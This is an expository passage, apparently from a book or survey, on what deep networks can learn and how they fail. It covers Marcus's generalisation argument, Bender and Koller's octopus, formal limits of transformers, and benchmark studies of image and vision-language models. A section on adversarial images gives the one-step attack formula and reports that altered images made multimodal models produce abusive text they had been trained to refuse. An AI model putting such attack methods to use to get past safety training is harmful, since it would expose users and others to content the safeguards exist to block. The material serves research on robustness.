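Marcus has a more specific argument about learning. The network that copied even numbers and failed on odd ones could have been a special case, since its last input was always 0. In *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, he argues that the problem is general. Suppose a network has a separate output unit for each word. With squared error and a linear output, the gradient for the weight from hidden unit $j$ to output unit $k$ is

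$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_{jk}}=(y_k-t_k)\,h_j$$

where $h_j$ is the hidden unit's output, $y_k$ is the network's answer and $t_k$ is the correct one. The correct answers for other output units do not appear. Whatever the network learns about when to output "rose" therefore leaves the weights into "blicket" unchanged. Marcus trained a network on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a lily is a lily", and it could not complete "a blicket is a". It failed even after he had taught it the word "blicket" in other sentences.

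People do extend such rules. Marcus and his colleagues played seven-month-old infants two minutes of invented sentences with the pattern ABA, such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li", and then sentences made entirely of new syllables. The infants paid attention longer when the pattern changed, as in "wo fe fe", so they had evidently learned something that did not depend on particular syllables.

The argument is valid for the networks Marcus studied, but its main premise is false for many transformers. GPT-2 uses the same vector $e_w$ for a word at input and output, and it scores each possible next word by the dot product $e_w\cdot h$, where $h$ is the final internal vector. If an attention head copies the vector for "blicket" into $h$, the score for "blicket" becomes the dot product of a vector with itself, which is usually much larger than its dot product with an unrelated vector. A head that has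 learned to copy "rose" can in principle copy any word, including one that was never the right answer in training.

Researchers have since found operations of this kind inside trained models. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, examined Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta, as it completed abstract patterns. Attention heads in the early layers converted words into variables such as A and B, based on which words matched. Heads in the middle layers predicted the next variable, and later heads retrieved the word that variable stood for.

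In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on the patterns Marcus had used with infants. A network saw one example of ABA or ABB, then two new words, and had to supply the third. To check whether it used an abstract rule, Li and Webb replaced the part of its internal vectors that represented one rule with the part that represented the other. If the network then gave the answer that fit the other rule, it had stored the rule separately from the words.

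The answers almost never switched in networks trained on 200 examples and always switched in networks trained on 100,000. With a vocabulary of 100 words, 5% of answers switched when there were two rules and 95% when there were ten. The network's design mattered much less. A plain network without attention also developed the abstract rule, although it took about twice as many training steps to reach full accuracy.

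In a harder test, half the words appeared only as A during training and half only as B. Li and Webb then reversed the roles. Networks with a 100-word vocabulary failed, while those with much larger vocabularies succeeded. This test is still easier than Marcus's "blicket" test because every word had been a correct answer at some point, but the result shows that gradient descent can find rules that apply to words in roles they have never had.

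Marcus never ruled out learned symbol manipulation of the kind these circuits perform, but they are evidence against his 2022 view that current deep learning cannot acquire it. His point about efficiency is better supported, since the infants needed two minutes of speech, after seven months of life, while the networks needed tens of thousands of examples to learn two patterns.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, accept that a network may learn a great deal about the structure of language but deny that it can learn meaning. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are the things people want to get across and concern something outside language. The training data of a pure language model contain only form, that is, the words themselves. Bender and Koller conclude that a model cannot learn the relation from any amount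 of text, because nothing in the words shows what they are about.

In their illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it learns to predict B's replies, and one day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for comments, the octopus can reply plausibly with "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say such things. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't give a useful answer because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

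Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Later language models give sensible advice, contrary to what the octopus story suggests. Part of the reason is that the octopus has read only two people's gossip, while a language model's training text includes survival guides and instructions for making spears. Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text is irrelevant, because people keep saying new things and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. Their conclusion follows only if the octopus memorises, since a learner that generalises can answer questions it has not seen before.

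A learner could also infer causes by comparing texts. In *Words as Difference Makers*, Pietsch (2026) argues that language models do this in training by finding which changes in a passage affect what comes next, much as an experimenter varies one condition at a time. From thousands of stories in which people met bears and either ran or stood still, the octopus could learn which choice tended to end badly. This would tell it about real bears only if the stories were a good sample of the world, a requirement Pietsch acknowledges.

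Bender and Koller's conclusion about meaning is harder to test than their prediction about behaviour. They write that if translation systems trained only on separate texts in two languages became as accurate as those trained on translated sentences, this would seem to contradict their view, unless accurate translation turned out not to require understanding. The same exception could be made for any text task, so success at one could not refute their conclusion. They also exempt systems trained on more than form, such as photographs linked to text or labels saying that one sentence follows from another. Most current language models get some of this extra information, so the argument in its original form no longer applies to them.

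### What assertions in a text can reveal

Text may itself contain clues about meaning. Programmers write tests such as `x = 3; assert x == 3`, which state that two expressions have the same value, and they usually write tests that pass. "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" does something similar in English. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked how much a perfect learner could work out from such assertions. They let it ask, for any two expressions $e$ and $e'$ and any surrounding context $\kappa$, whether the two have the same value there:

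$$\aleph(e,e'\mid\kappa)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } e \text{ and } e' \text{ have the same value in } \kappa\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The learner succeeds if it can represent each expression so that a second program, without making any more queries, can use the representations to tell whether any two expressions are equal in any context.

In some languages, such as simple arithmetic, an expression has the same value wherever it occurs. Merrill and colleagues call these languages strongly transparent and prove that the learner always succeeds with them. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, queries whether each one equals the expression, and represents the expression by the position of the first string that does. If "4" is the first string equal to "2+2", then "4", "2+2" and "1+3" all get the position of "4". Two expressions have the same value exactly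 when their positions match.

The learner can fail when values depend on context. Merrill and colleagues describe a family of programming languages, each with a hidden number $M$ that may be infinite. Every program contains a number $n$ and a function that returns whether $n<M$. The learner has to determine when this function equals "True". If it asks about every $n$ up to 1,000 and the answer is always yes, $M$ could still be either infinite or 1,001, in which case the function is false from $n=1{,}001$ onwards. The same ambiguity remains at larger numbers after any finite number of questions.

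This proof is correct, but the limit is mild. A person with the same assertions and no other information could not find $M$ either. The learner also has to be right in every one of infinitely many contexts. Merrill and colleagues note that if $n$ has a maximum, the learner can find what it needs by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for a maximum of a million. They say they prove nothing about natural languages, although they expect a similar result to hold.

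Experiments suggest that meaning is harder to learn when it depends on context. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) trained language models only on expressions from a logical language. When the language was strongly transparent, the models could consistently evaluate and compare expressions. When the researchers removed only the transparency, performance fell substantially.

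A more favourable theorem followed in 2022. William Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen showed that a perfect language model would contain enough information to tell which sentences entail which, provided that the writers of its training text avoid saying things that add nothing. If "Rex is a poodle" is true, then "Rex is a dog" must be true as well. Adding the second sentence after the first is therefore as pointless as saying "Rex is a dog" twice. Write $p(xy)$ for the probability that a text consists of sentence $x$ and then sentence $y$, and $p(x)$ for the probability that it consists of $x$ alone. Under their model of writers, $x$ entails $y$ exactly when

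$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x)}=\frac{p(yy)}{p(y)}$$

All four quantities are probabilities of strings, so the test uses only form. It identifies which conclusions follow from a text, but it does not link the word "dog" to any animal.

In 2024, however, Merrill and other colleagues tried a similar test on actual language models, and it identified entailments well above chance but in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicted. They suspected that the theory had left out people's habit of restating and explaining what they have just said. The models had learned something about entailment, but not for the reason given in the proof.

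### Meaning as conceptual role

In 2022 Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill rejected Bender and Koller's definition of meaning. They argue that a concept gets much of its meaning from its relations to other concepts. People understand "unicorn" even though there are no unicorns to point at, and they understand "prime number" mainly by knowing what follows from a number being prime. A language model's internal states could be related to one another in similar ways, in which case the model would have captured part of what the words mean.

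One way to test this view is to imagine swapping "left" and "right" in every text ever written. Every inference would still work. The texts would say that most people are left-handed and that the heart lies slightly to the right, and both claims would fit with all the other swapped texts. A model trained on them would do as well in a reading exam as one trained on the originals, but a robot that used the model would turn the wrong way. Roles within language therefore leave something out, and Bender and Koller are right that text alone cannot supply it, though a few labelled photographs would be enough for the model to learn which way is left. The missing information matters for acting in the world and describing pictures, but much less for drawing conclusions from a text, which is the ability in dispute between Marcus and his opponents.

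### Missing text

The computer scientist Walid Saba gives a different reason to think that text is not enough. Speakers leave out whatever they expect their listeners to know already, and listeners fill in the gaps from shared knowledge. Because this knowledge is not in the text, Saba argues, a system that learns only from text can't acquire it.

Saba's *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation*, in Communications of the ACM, gives the example of a sentence in which the speaker visits Barcelona at a time when "it" beats Real Madrid and prepares for an independence vote. The sentence names only Barcelona, but it refers to the city the speaker visited, the football team that won and the population that prepared to vote. Saba reports that every language model he tested identified the place itself as the winner of the match. He predicts that such models will always fail on sentences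 like this, because there are infinitely many and no training set can contain them all.

Saba's prediction doesn't follow from the example, because writers often state what others leave out. Encyclopedias explain that Barcelona has a football club, and sports pages use hundreds of city names for teams, so a model can learn the pattern and apply it to a city it has never seen used that way. A small number of patterns can produce an infinite number of sentences. Saba's prediction depends on his description of a trained network as a kind of fuzzy look-up table that finds the most similar example, but the circuits that Li and Webb found do not fit that description.

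The size of modern training sets also weakens the argument. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that people learn language from 10 to 100 million words, while large models train on trillions of words and word pieces. If people state an obvious fact only once in every 100 million words, a trillion words of text will still contain it about 10,000 times. A subtler problem is that writers prefer to mention what is unusual. Bender and Koller note that the distribution of words may not match the distribution of things, giving the example of four-legged dogs. Few people bother to write that a dog has four legs. Adding more text of the same kind doesn't correct these misleading proportions, but adding a different kind, such as a textbook of animal anatomy, might.

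Saba also claims that the design of neural networks forces them to treat "the ancient capital of Portugal" and "Guimarães" as interchangeable. Someone who doesn't know that Guimarães is the ancient capital may want to know where the ancient capital is without wanting to know where Guimarães is. A transformer doesn't have to treat the two expressions as interchangeable, because it computes different vectors for them and computes these again in each sentence.

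### Fixed depth and written steps

Theorists have also asked what transformers can compute, regardless of how they are trained. A transformer passes each word through the same number of layers, however hard the question is. It processes all the words in a layer at once but runs the layers in sequence, so the number of layers limits how many steps can depend on earlier ones. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2022 that a circuit of fixed depth can compute anything a transformer computes in one pass, if the transformer stores its numbers with limited precision. Each unit in the circuit simply checks whether enough of its inputs are on.

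Most computer scientists believe, though no one has proved, that such circuits cannot keep track of five cups on a table through an unlimited series of swaps. If they are right, no transformer can do so in a single pass. In practice, the limit may matter only for very long series. A network could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Ten rounds would cover 1,024 swaps, and large models have dozens of layers. The theorem doesn't rule out multiplication, because such circuits can multiply numbers of any length. Minerva's trouble with four-digit multiplication, which Marcus cited in 2022, must therefore have had another cause.

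Learning is a tighter constraint, because networks often fail to apply what they learn from short strings to longer ones. Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks, using strings of up to 40 symbols, and tested them on strings of up to 500. They grouped the tasks by the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks formal languages by the kind of memory needed to process them. Some tasks, such as deciding whether a string contains an even number of 1s, need only a fixed amount of memory. Reversing a string requires a stack, where the last item in is the first out, and duplicating a string requires something like a tape that a machine can read and write in any order. Recurrent networks generally handled longer strings on the fixed-memory tasks but not on the others, unless the researchers added a stack or a tape. Transformers failed on longer strings even in some fixed-memory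 tasks, including checking for an even number of 1s.

Marcus took this as evidence that a system's built-in design largely governs how it generalises. Li and Webb found that design hardly mattered, but they did not test patterns longer than those used in training, so the two results are compatible. Griffiths and colleagues point out that better ways of representing position have since helped transformers handle longer inputs.

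Writing out intermediate steps raises the limit. A model tracking the cups can write down their order after the first swap, read it back, write down the order after the second, and continue for as long as it has room. Each pass then handles only one swap. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that if the number of written steps may grow as a polynomial in the length of the problem, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. Fodor and Pylyshyn had argued that networks "cannot, by their very nature, support an expandable memory", because adding memory would mean adding units and rewiring the network. A model that writes down its steps can add text without any rewiring, and it still counts as deep learning alone.

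The proof assumes that the model carries out each step correctly. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors and no corrections, it completes 100 steps correctly only 37% of the time. A model that can solve a problem in principle may therefore still usually get it wrong.

### Facts that appear once

Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no rule, so a language model can't work them out by reasoning and has to guess any it hasn't seen. In 2025, Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang used this to derive a lower limit on how often a language model makes up facts.

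Suppose the training text contains $N$ statements of people's birthdays, and that each statement concerns person $i$ with probability $p_i$, independently of the others. The expected share of statements about people whose birthday appears exactly once is

$$\frac1N\sum_i N\,p_i(1-p_i)^{N-1}=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N-1}$$

The sum on the right is also the probability that a new question, drawn in the same way, is about somebody whom none of $N-1$ earlier statements mentions. So when $N$ is large, the share of facts that appear once is a good estimate of the chance that the next question is about a fact that never appears. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised this estimate.

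If 20% of the birthday statements are the only ones about their person, about 20% of new questions will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. It has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing each correctly, so a model that always answers will be wrong just under 20% of the time. The facts seen once are not themselves the ones it must get wrong, since it may have memorised them. They only reveal how many others are missing. In simplified form, the full result is

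$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\; s-\frac{2}{m}-\varepsilon_N-\delta$$

where $s$ is the share of facts seen once, $m$ is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), and $\varepsilon_N$ is a correction for chance that shrinks as the training text grows. The last term, $\delta$, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the text. Training to predict text tends to keep $\delta$ small, because a model with a large mismatch could improve its predictions just by rescaling some of its probabilities.

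A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no false statements. This does not contradict the theorem. People who write about birthdays usually give a date, so such a model matches the text very badly, $\delta$ is large, and the lower limit falls to zero or below. The bound applies to a model that imitates its training text faithfully, and developers can train it further to abstain. Kalai and colleagues blame the usual way of scoring tests for the fact that models still guess. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with any chance of being right is worth making. They suggest announcing a confidence threshold $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model with probability $p$ of being right then expects to gain

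$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points, and guessing pays only for a model that is more than 75% sure.

Proofs like these establish limits for a whole class of models under stated conditions, and a developer can often escape a limit by changing one of the conditions, for instance by letting the model write out its steps or decline to answer. The proofs don't predict how many swaps a particular model can follow before it loses track of the cups, or how many birthdays it will make up when it doesn't know the real ones. Two models with the same design and theoretical limits can differ widely on both, depending on their training, and only testing the models can show how much they differ.

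## Experiments on how image networks fail

The residual networks that won the 2015 ImageNet contest left the correct class out of their five best guesses for 3.57% of images. Andrej Karpathy, a Stanford student who had trained himself on the task, did so for 5.1% of a sample. Perception looked solved by then, unlike language understanding. The contest took its test photographs from the same collection as its training photographs, an advantage that critics of language models rarely gave those models. They preferred to make up new questions or reword old ones. From 2013 onwards, researchers tested image networks in a similar way, by changing a picture without changing the object in it and checking whether the network's answer changed.

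### Adversarial images

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a trained network give a chosen wrong answer. They started with photographs that the network classified correctly, such as one of a school bus, and altered them too faintly for a person to notice. The network then labeled every one "ostrich". Researchers call a picture altered this way an adversarial image.

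On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a typical size of 0.06, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as large, used as a control, made the digits hard for people to read, yet the network still classified 51% of them correctly. The direction of the change therefore mattered far more than its size. Many of the adversarial images also fooled other networks, including some trained on different examples.

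A year later Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy found a way to make such images in a single step. Training works out how the error $E$ depends on each weight and moves the weights so that the error falls. The attack works out how the error depends on each pixel and moves the pixels so that it rises:

$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\text{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial E}{\partial x}\right)$$

Every pixel value goes up or down by the same small amount $\epsilon$. In the best-known example, a network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. With $\epsilon=0.007$, about the smallest step in brightness that an ordinary image file can record, it labelled the altered photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

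Many researchers had assumed that deep networks were vulnerable because they are so non-linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are too linear. If a unit computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs and every input moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the sum, the sum changes by

$$\epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|=\epsilon\,m\,n$$

where $m$ is the average size of the weights. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. With an average weight of 0.01 and $\epsilon=0.007$, the sum changes by about 10.5, which in a softmax multiplies the odds of a class by more than 30,000. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. They typically change the sum by about $\epsilon m\sqrt n$, or 0.03, if the weights are similar in size.

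If this explanation is right, shallow models should be vulnerable too, and they are. With a larger $\epsilon$ of 0.25, a linear classifier got 99.9% of altered digits wrong and a network with hidden layers got 89.4% wrong. Adding altered digits to the network's training data cut its error rate on such digits to 17.9%. Because shallow models also fail, adversarial images are poor evidence against depth in particular.

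Adversarial images have been hard to defend against. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine newly published defences and broke seven of them, six completely and one partially. Training networks on adversarial images has held up better. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues used it to reach 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, where ordinary networks get about 95% right without an attack. They estimated that people would score about 90% on the attacked images, because some attacks change what such a small picture shows.

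Models that combine an image network with a language model are also vulnerable to altered images. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that such images could make these models produce abusive text they had been trained to refuse. Existing attacks that altered text were much less effective, although Andy Zou and colleagues published a stronger one within weeks.

### Errors or unfamiliar features

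Researchers disagree about what adversarial images reveal. Perhaps a network learns roughly the right features and the attack exploits gaps between them, in which case the wrong answers are plain errors of perception. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT argued in 2019 that the faint changes in these images are often real features, patterns that people do not notice but that predict the class in ordinary photographs.

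They tested this with a training set in which every label looked wrong. They altered each CIFAR-10 photograph slightly, until an ordinary network put it in the next class on the list, and relabelled it to match. A cat became "deer" and a deer became "dog". Then they trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. It classified 43.7% of them correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. A network relying on features people can see would have learned to call cats "deer" and been wrong nearly every time. The new network must have learned something about real deer from changes that people could not see.

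This control doesn't cover every adversarial image. Preetum Nakkiran replied that he could build adversarial images that fooled one network without fooling others, and that a new network trained on them learned nothing useful about the true classes. Some adversarial images therefore reflect only errors in the network. In 2023 Ang Li and colleagues found that the hidden features were of little use to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of a picture. The features therefore look more like shortcuts for labelling photographs than general facts about deer.

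People may also be somewhat sensitive to these features. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues reported in 2018 that images with an added pattern designed to fool several networks also shifted people's answers when they saw the images for less than a tenth of a second. The pattern had much less effect when it was flipped upside down, which kept its strength but disrupted its content. People with more time to look do not confuse a panda with a gibbon. The dispute matters little to someone who has to rely on a network, because on either account the network's answer can depend on something the user cannot see.

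### Texture against shape

Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested a more familiar pair of features in 2018. They used an algorithm that repaints one picture in the texture of another to make 1,280 images with conflicting cues, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used only source pictures that all the networks in the test had classified correctly, so a network that missed the cat could not simply have failed to learn what cats look like. The score, called shape bias, leaves out answers that match neither cue:

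$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{\text{answers that match the shape}}{\text{answers that match the shape or the texture}}$$

People scored 96%. ResNet-50, a residual network with 50 layers, scored 22% and labelled the cat "Indian elephant".

When Geirhos and colleagues trained the same network on ImageNet photographs repainted in the textures of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class, its shape bias rose to 81%. The network's design had therefore not forced it to prefer texture, but ordinary ImageNet training had given it little reason to prefer shape. Scale also helps, as a Google vision transformer with 22 billion parameters reached 87% in 2023. In 2024 Paul Gavrikov and colleagues found that rewording the question alone could move a vision-language model's shape bias between 49% and 72%.

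A test that sets two cues against each other shows which one a network follows, but not how well it would do with only one of them. In 2025, Tom Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of cue at a time. They concluded that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, rather than on texture, and lose much of their accuracy when local shapes are disrupted. Newer designs and training methods reduced this dependence considerably.

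### A network that ignores arrangement

Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge had already shown how far local pieces could go. Their network BagNet, published in 2019, is a ResNet-50 in which filters one pixel wide replace most of the larger ones, so that no unit can take in more than a small square of the picture. BagNet computes a vector $h(p)$ for each of $N$ overlapping patches and gives class $k$ the score

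$$s_k=\frac1N\sum_{p=1}^{N} w_k\cdot h(p)$$

BagNet adds up the scores of its patches, so rearranging the patches would not change the total. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, each about 2% of the picture, the correct class was among its five best guesses 87.6% of the time. This error rate of 12.4% is lower than the 15.3% with which deep learning won the 2012 contest. BagNet sometimes relied on odd patches. It recognised the tench largely from fingers, because anglers often hold up this fish for the camera.

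Ordinary networks can use the arrangement of local patterns in an image but may not need to. Brendel and Bethge tested this by scrambling photographs to destroy the overall shapes while keeping the local patterns. The top-5 accuracy of VGG-16, a popular convolutional network from 2014, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. Deeper networks resembled BagNet less.

BagNet's formula is almost the same as the one for averaging word vectors and passing the result to a linear classifier. If the patches were words, BagNet could not distinguish "John promised Mary to leave" from "John promised to leave Mary". Counting short runs of words was enough to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 classes with 98.6% accuracy, and collecting small patches is likewise enough to do well on ImageNet. A model can score well on either test while ignoring most of the structure that critics said networks missed in language.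 Much of deep learning's reputation in vision therefore rested on a test that did not require the visual equivalent of grammar.

### Corrupted and newly collected photographs

Nobody designs fog or camera shake to fool a network, so Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich built a milder test. ImageNet-C, published in 2019, applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow and heavy file compression, to the ImageNet test photographs at five levels of severity. Networks may not train on any of the 15. For each kind of corruption $c$, the score compares a network's errors with those of AlexNet, the 2012 winner:

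$$\text{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

where $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate at severity $s$. Averaged over all 15 corruptions, ResNet-50 scored 76.7%, so it made about a quarter fewer errors than AlexNet. But it made fewer errors on clean photographs to begin with. When Hendrycks and Dietterich measured only how much each network's errors rose above its clean error, ResNet-50 scored 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet. Three years of better designs had improved recognition without making it any less sensitive to bad weather.

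Training on one corruption does not necessarily help with another. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained on a single type of distortion could outperform people on that type and still fail on a similar one. For instance, a network trained on random black and white dots failed on random grey noise. More varied training data worked better. By late 2019, Qizhe Xie and colleagues had lowered the ImageNet-C score to 28.3% with a network that also learned from 300 million unlabelled photographs. Some of those photographs were probably blurred or badly compressed, so the corruptions were less new to this network than to ResNet-50.

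In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, the website that had supplied many of the images in ImageNet, and followed ImageNet's original instructions for choosing and labelling them as closely as they could. Networks were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs than on the original test. One of the best networks dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. Years of tuning on the original test did not seem to have caused the drop, because the networks kept almost the same ranking and the better ones lost slightly less accuracy.

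Part of the drop came from how Recht and colleagues matched the difficulty of the two sets. They estimated how easy each photograph was from the share of paid workers who agreed with its label, but only a few workers judged each one. Logan Engstrom and colleagues showed in 2020 that chance errors in these estimates had let harder photographs into the new set. After they corrected for this, only about 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. But five people whom Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues trained to use all 1,000 classes were equally accurate on both sets, while every network did worse on the new one.

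Later networks narrowed the gap. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match 400 million pictures from the web with their captions, without training on ImageNet's labels. It scored 76.2% on the original test, the same as a 101-layer residual network, but did better on Recht's new photographs (70.1% against 64.3%) and on sketches of the same objects (60.2% against 25.2%). Alex Fang and colleagues traced most of this advantage to the variety of CLIP's training pictures, not to the captions. By 2022 the best networks got about 84% of Recht's photographs right, more than any network in his study had scored on the originals.

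### Odd poses and small shifts

Michael Alcorn and colleagues took 3D computer models of 30 familiar objects that Inception-v3, a Google network, recognised in their usual poses, and rendered each one in random poses. The network misclassified about 97% of these images. It labelled a school bus on its side a "punching bag" or a "snowplow", and turning an object by about 10 degrees was sometimes enough to change the label. Two other networks trained on ImageNet also misclassified more than 99% of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong.

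The 97% figure exaggerates the problem for everyday use, since photographs rarely show objects from angles such as a bus seen from below. In 2022, Amro Abbas and Stéphane Deny ran a less extreme test, comparing networks' accuracy on the same objects upright and in unusual orientations. Across 38 networks, accuracy fell by an average of 29.5 points. The best of them, which Xie and colleagues had trained on 300 million extra photographs, lost 14.5 points. In 2024, Deny and other colleagues added people and multimodal models, which take both images and text. Google's Gemini 1.5 performed well and the other models did not. People also performed well, but their accuracy fell to the level of the networks when they saw each picture only briefly. Recognising an upturned chair may take people some extra thought that a single pass through a network does not include.

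A convolutional network that skips positions is no longer guaranteed to be equivariant, so moving an object sideways can change the network's answer. Aharon Azulay and Yair Weiss measured this effect in 2018. They placed a photograph in a larger frame, moved it by one pixel and filled the gap in several ways to rule out the edges as the cause. In some modern networks the top answer changed up to about 30% of the time. Training on shifted copies had helped only with pictures composed like those in the training set. Photographers usually place an object near the centre and make it fairly large, so the networks had seldom been trained on small objects near the edge.

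Richard Zhang partly fixed the problem in 2019 by blurring each feature map slightly before skipping positions. With this change, ResNet-50 gave the same answer to two shifted copies of a photograph 91% of the time instead of 89%, and its accuracy rose a little. Other designs guarantee the same answer, but only if the pixels that leave one side of the frame reappear on the other, which does not happen when a camera moves. Ofir Shifman and Weiss tested realistic one-pixel shifts in 2024. These shifts could still fool networks with the guarantee 11% of the time, and in leading large models, including an open version of CLIP, they significantly changed the internal description of the picture for about 40% of images.

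### Captions with the same words

Networks can usually classify photographs without working out who is doing what. *Winoground* (2022) tests this skill directly. Each item has two pictures and two captions made of the same words, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A model scores how well each caption fits each picture. It passes an item on the strictest measure, the group score, only if both correct pairings score higher than both wrong ones. A model that scores at random passes 16.7% of items, because there are six equally likely combinations for the top two scores and only one consists of the two correct pairings.

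A model that ignored word order would pass no items, because it would give both captions the same score. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports group scores of 8.75% for CLIP and 10.75% for SigLIP 2, a newer Google model of the same type. Both do worse than guessing because they treat the two captions as nearly equivalent. The picture that scores higher with one caption usually scores higher with the other too, so the model fails the item.

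Some of the items are unfair. People passed 93% of those with symbolic pictures but only 41% of those that depend on what a speaker is likely to mean. *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) found that many items also require common sense or spotting a tiny detail, and identified 171 without such complications. CLIP scores 9.4% on those, barely better than on the full set.

Earlier tests had a different flaw. *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (2026) describes ARO, a test with more than 50,000 cases, on which the model BLIP chose "the grass is eating the horse" over the correct caption with 81% confidence. Many of ARO's wrong captions are absurd, so a text model can reject them without the picture. This makes BLIP's mistake look worse, since knowledge of English alone would have been enough to avoid it. A later test, SugarCrepe, uses wrong captions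 that sound natural, and text models without the picture do no better than chance on it.

Multimodal models built around a large language model do much better than CLIP. The same 2026 paper reports a Winoground group score of 66%, a record for open models, with help from a parser that identifies who does what to whom in each caption. People pass about 86% of the items. *BEiTScore* (2026) notes that many models of CLIP's type still struggle to beat chance.

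Wording also affects models' answers about simple scenes. Trafton (2025), in *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition*, asked leading models where objects lay on an uncluttered table, for example whether one was to the left of another. Rewording the question without changing its logical meaning could lower their scores. Such mistakes could come from either the vision or the language part of the model, so isolating vision requires tests with very little language.

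### Puzzles for young children

In *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected 388 visual puzzles like those in children's activity books, including mazes, hidden differences, shadows to match and stacks of blocks to count. The pictures contain little text, the questions average 26 words, and two experts checked that each question could be answered mainly by looking at the picture. Sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1%. The best model in January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 34.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%.

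The gap between adults and models was widest on tasks where a description in words helps least. Adults counted the blocks in every stack correctly, including those hidden behind others, but no model got more than 20.5% of the stacks right. On mazes, adults scored 95% and Gemini 30%. Models often followed a line correctly until it crossed another and then continued along the wrong one. Chen and colleagues think this happens because the models turn shapes into something like a verbal description, which loses the exact curves. That would explain why the models did better on patterns with a rule that is easy to state, such as a rotation. The study also tested three image generators, which drew their answers instead of writing them, and none solved a single maze.

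Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the puzzles to 80 children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12. Most of the models scored below the average three-year-old. Gemini scored above the three-year-olds but about 20 points below the six-year-olds. This comparison is rough, because 20 points on such a short test is four puzzles and all the children came from one school. The comparison with adults, however, used the full set of puzzles.

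Scores on BabyVision then rose quickly, most of all for models that could write and run code. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| | Without running code | Running code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2 | |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 49.7 | |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 64.7 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7 | 85.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | 88.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | | 90.5 |
| Adults | 94.1 | |

The scores for the two Qwen models come from Qwen, a team at the Chinese company Alibaba. *Kimi K3*, the description that its rival Moonshot published with a new model, reports the scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. When it can run code, Claude Fable 5 scores within four points of adults. A program can enlarge part of a picture, compare two shapes pixel by pixel or search a maze for the way out, so the network no longer has to do all of this in its layers. But a model that runs code is a neurosymbolic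 system, not deep learning alone. Without code, Qwen3.8-27B scores 28 points below adults. Its predecessor of the same size scored 28.9%, and such a large jump in one generation may partly reflect training on similar puzzles.

Vision and language can be compared within one model, Qwen3.8-27B. It scores 89.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions in text. Experts in the relevant fields scored about 65% on the larger collection those questions come from. The model therefore does better than specialists on written questions but worse than ordinary adults on children's picture puzzles. This reverses Marcus's contrast, at least for exam questions, which are not a full test of language understanding.

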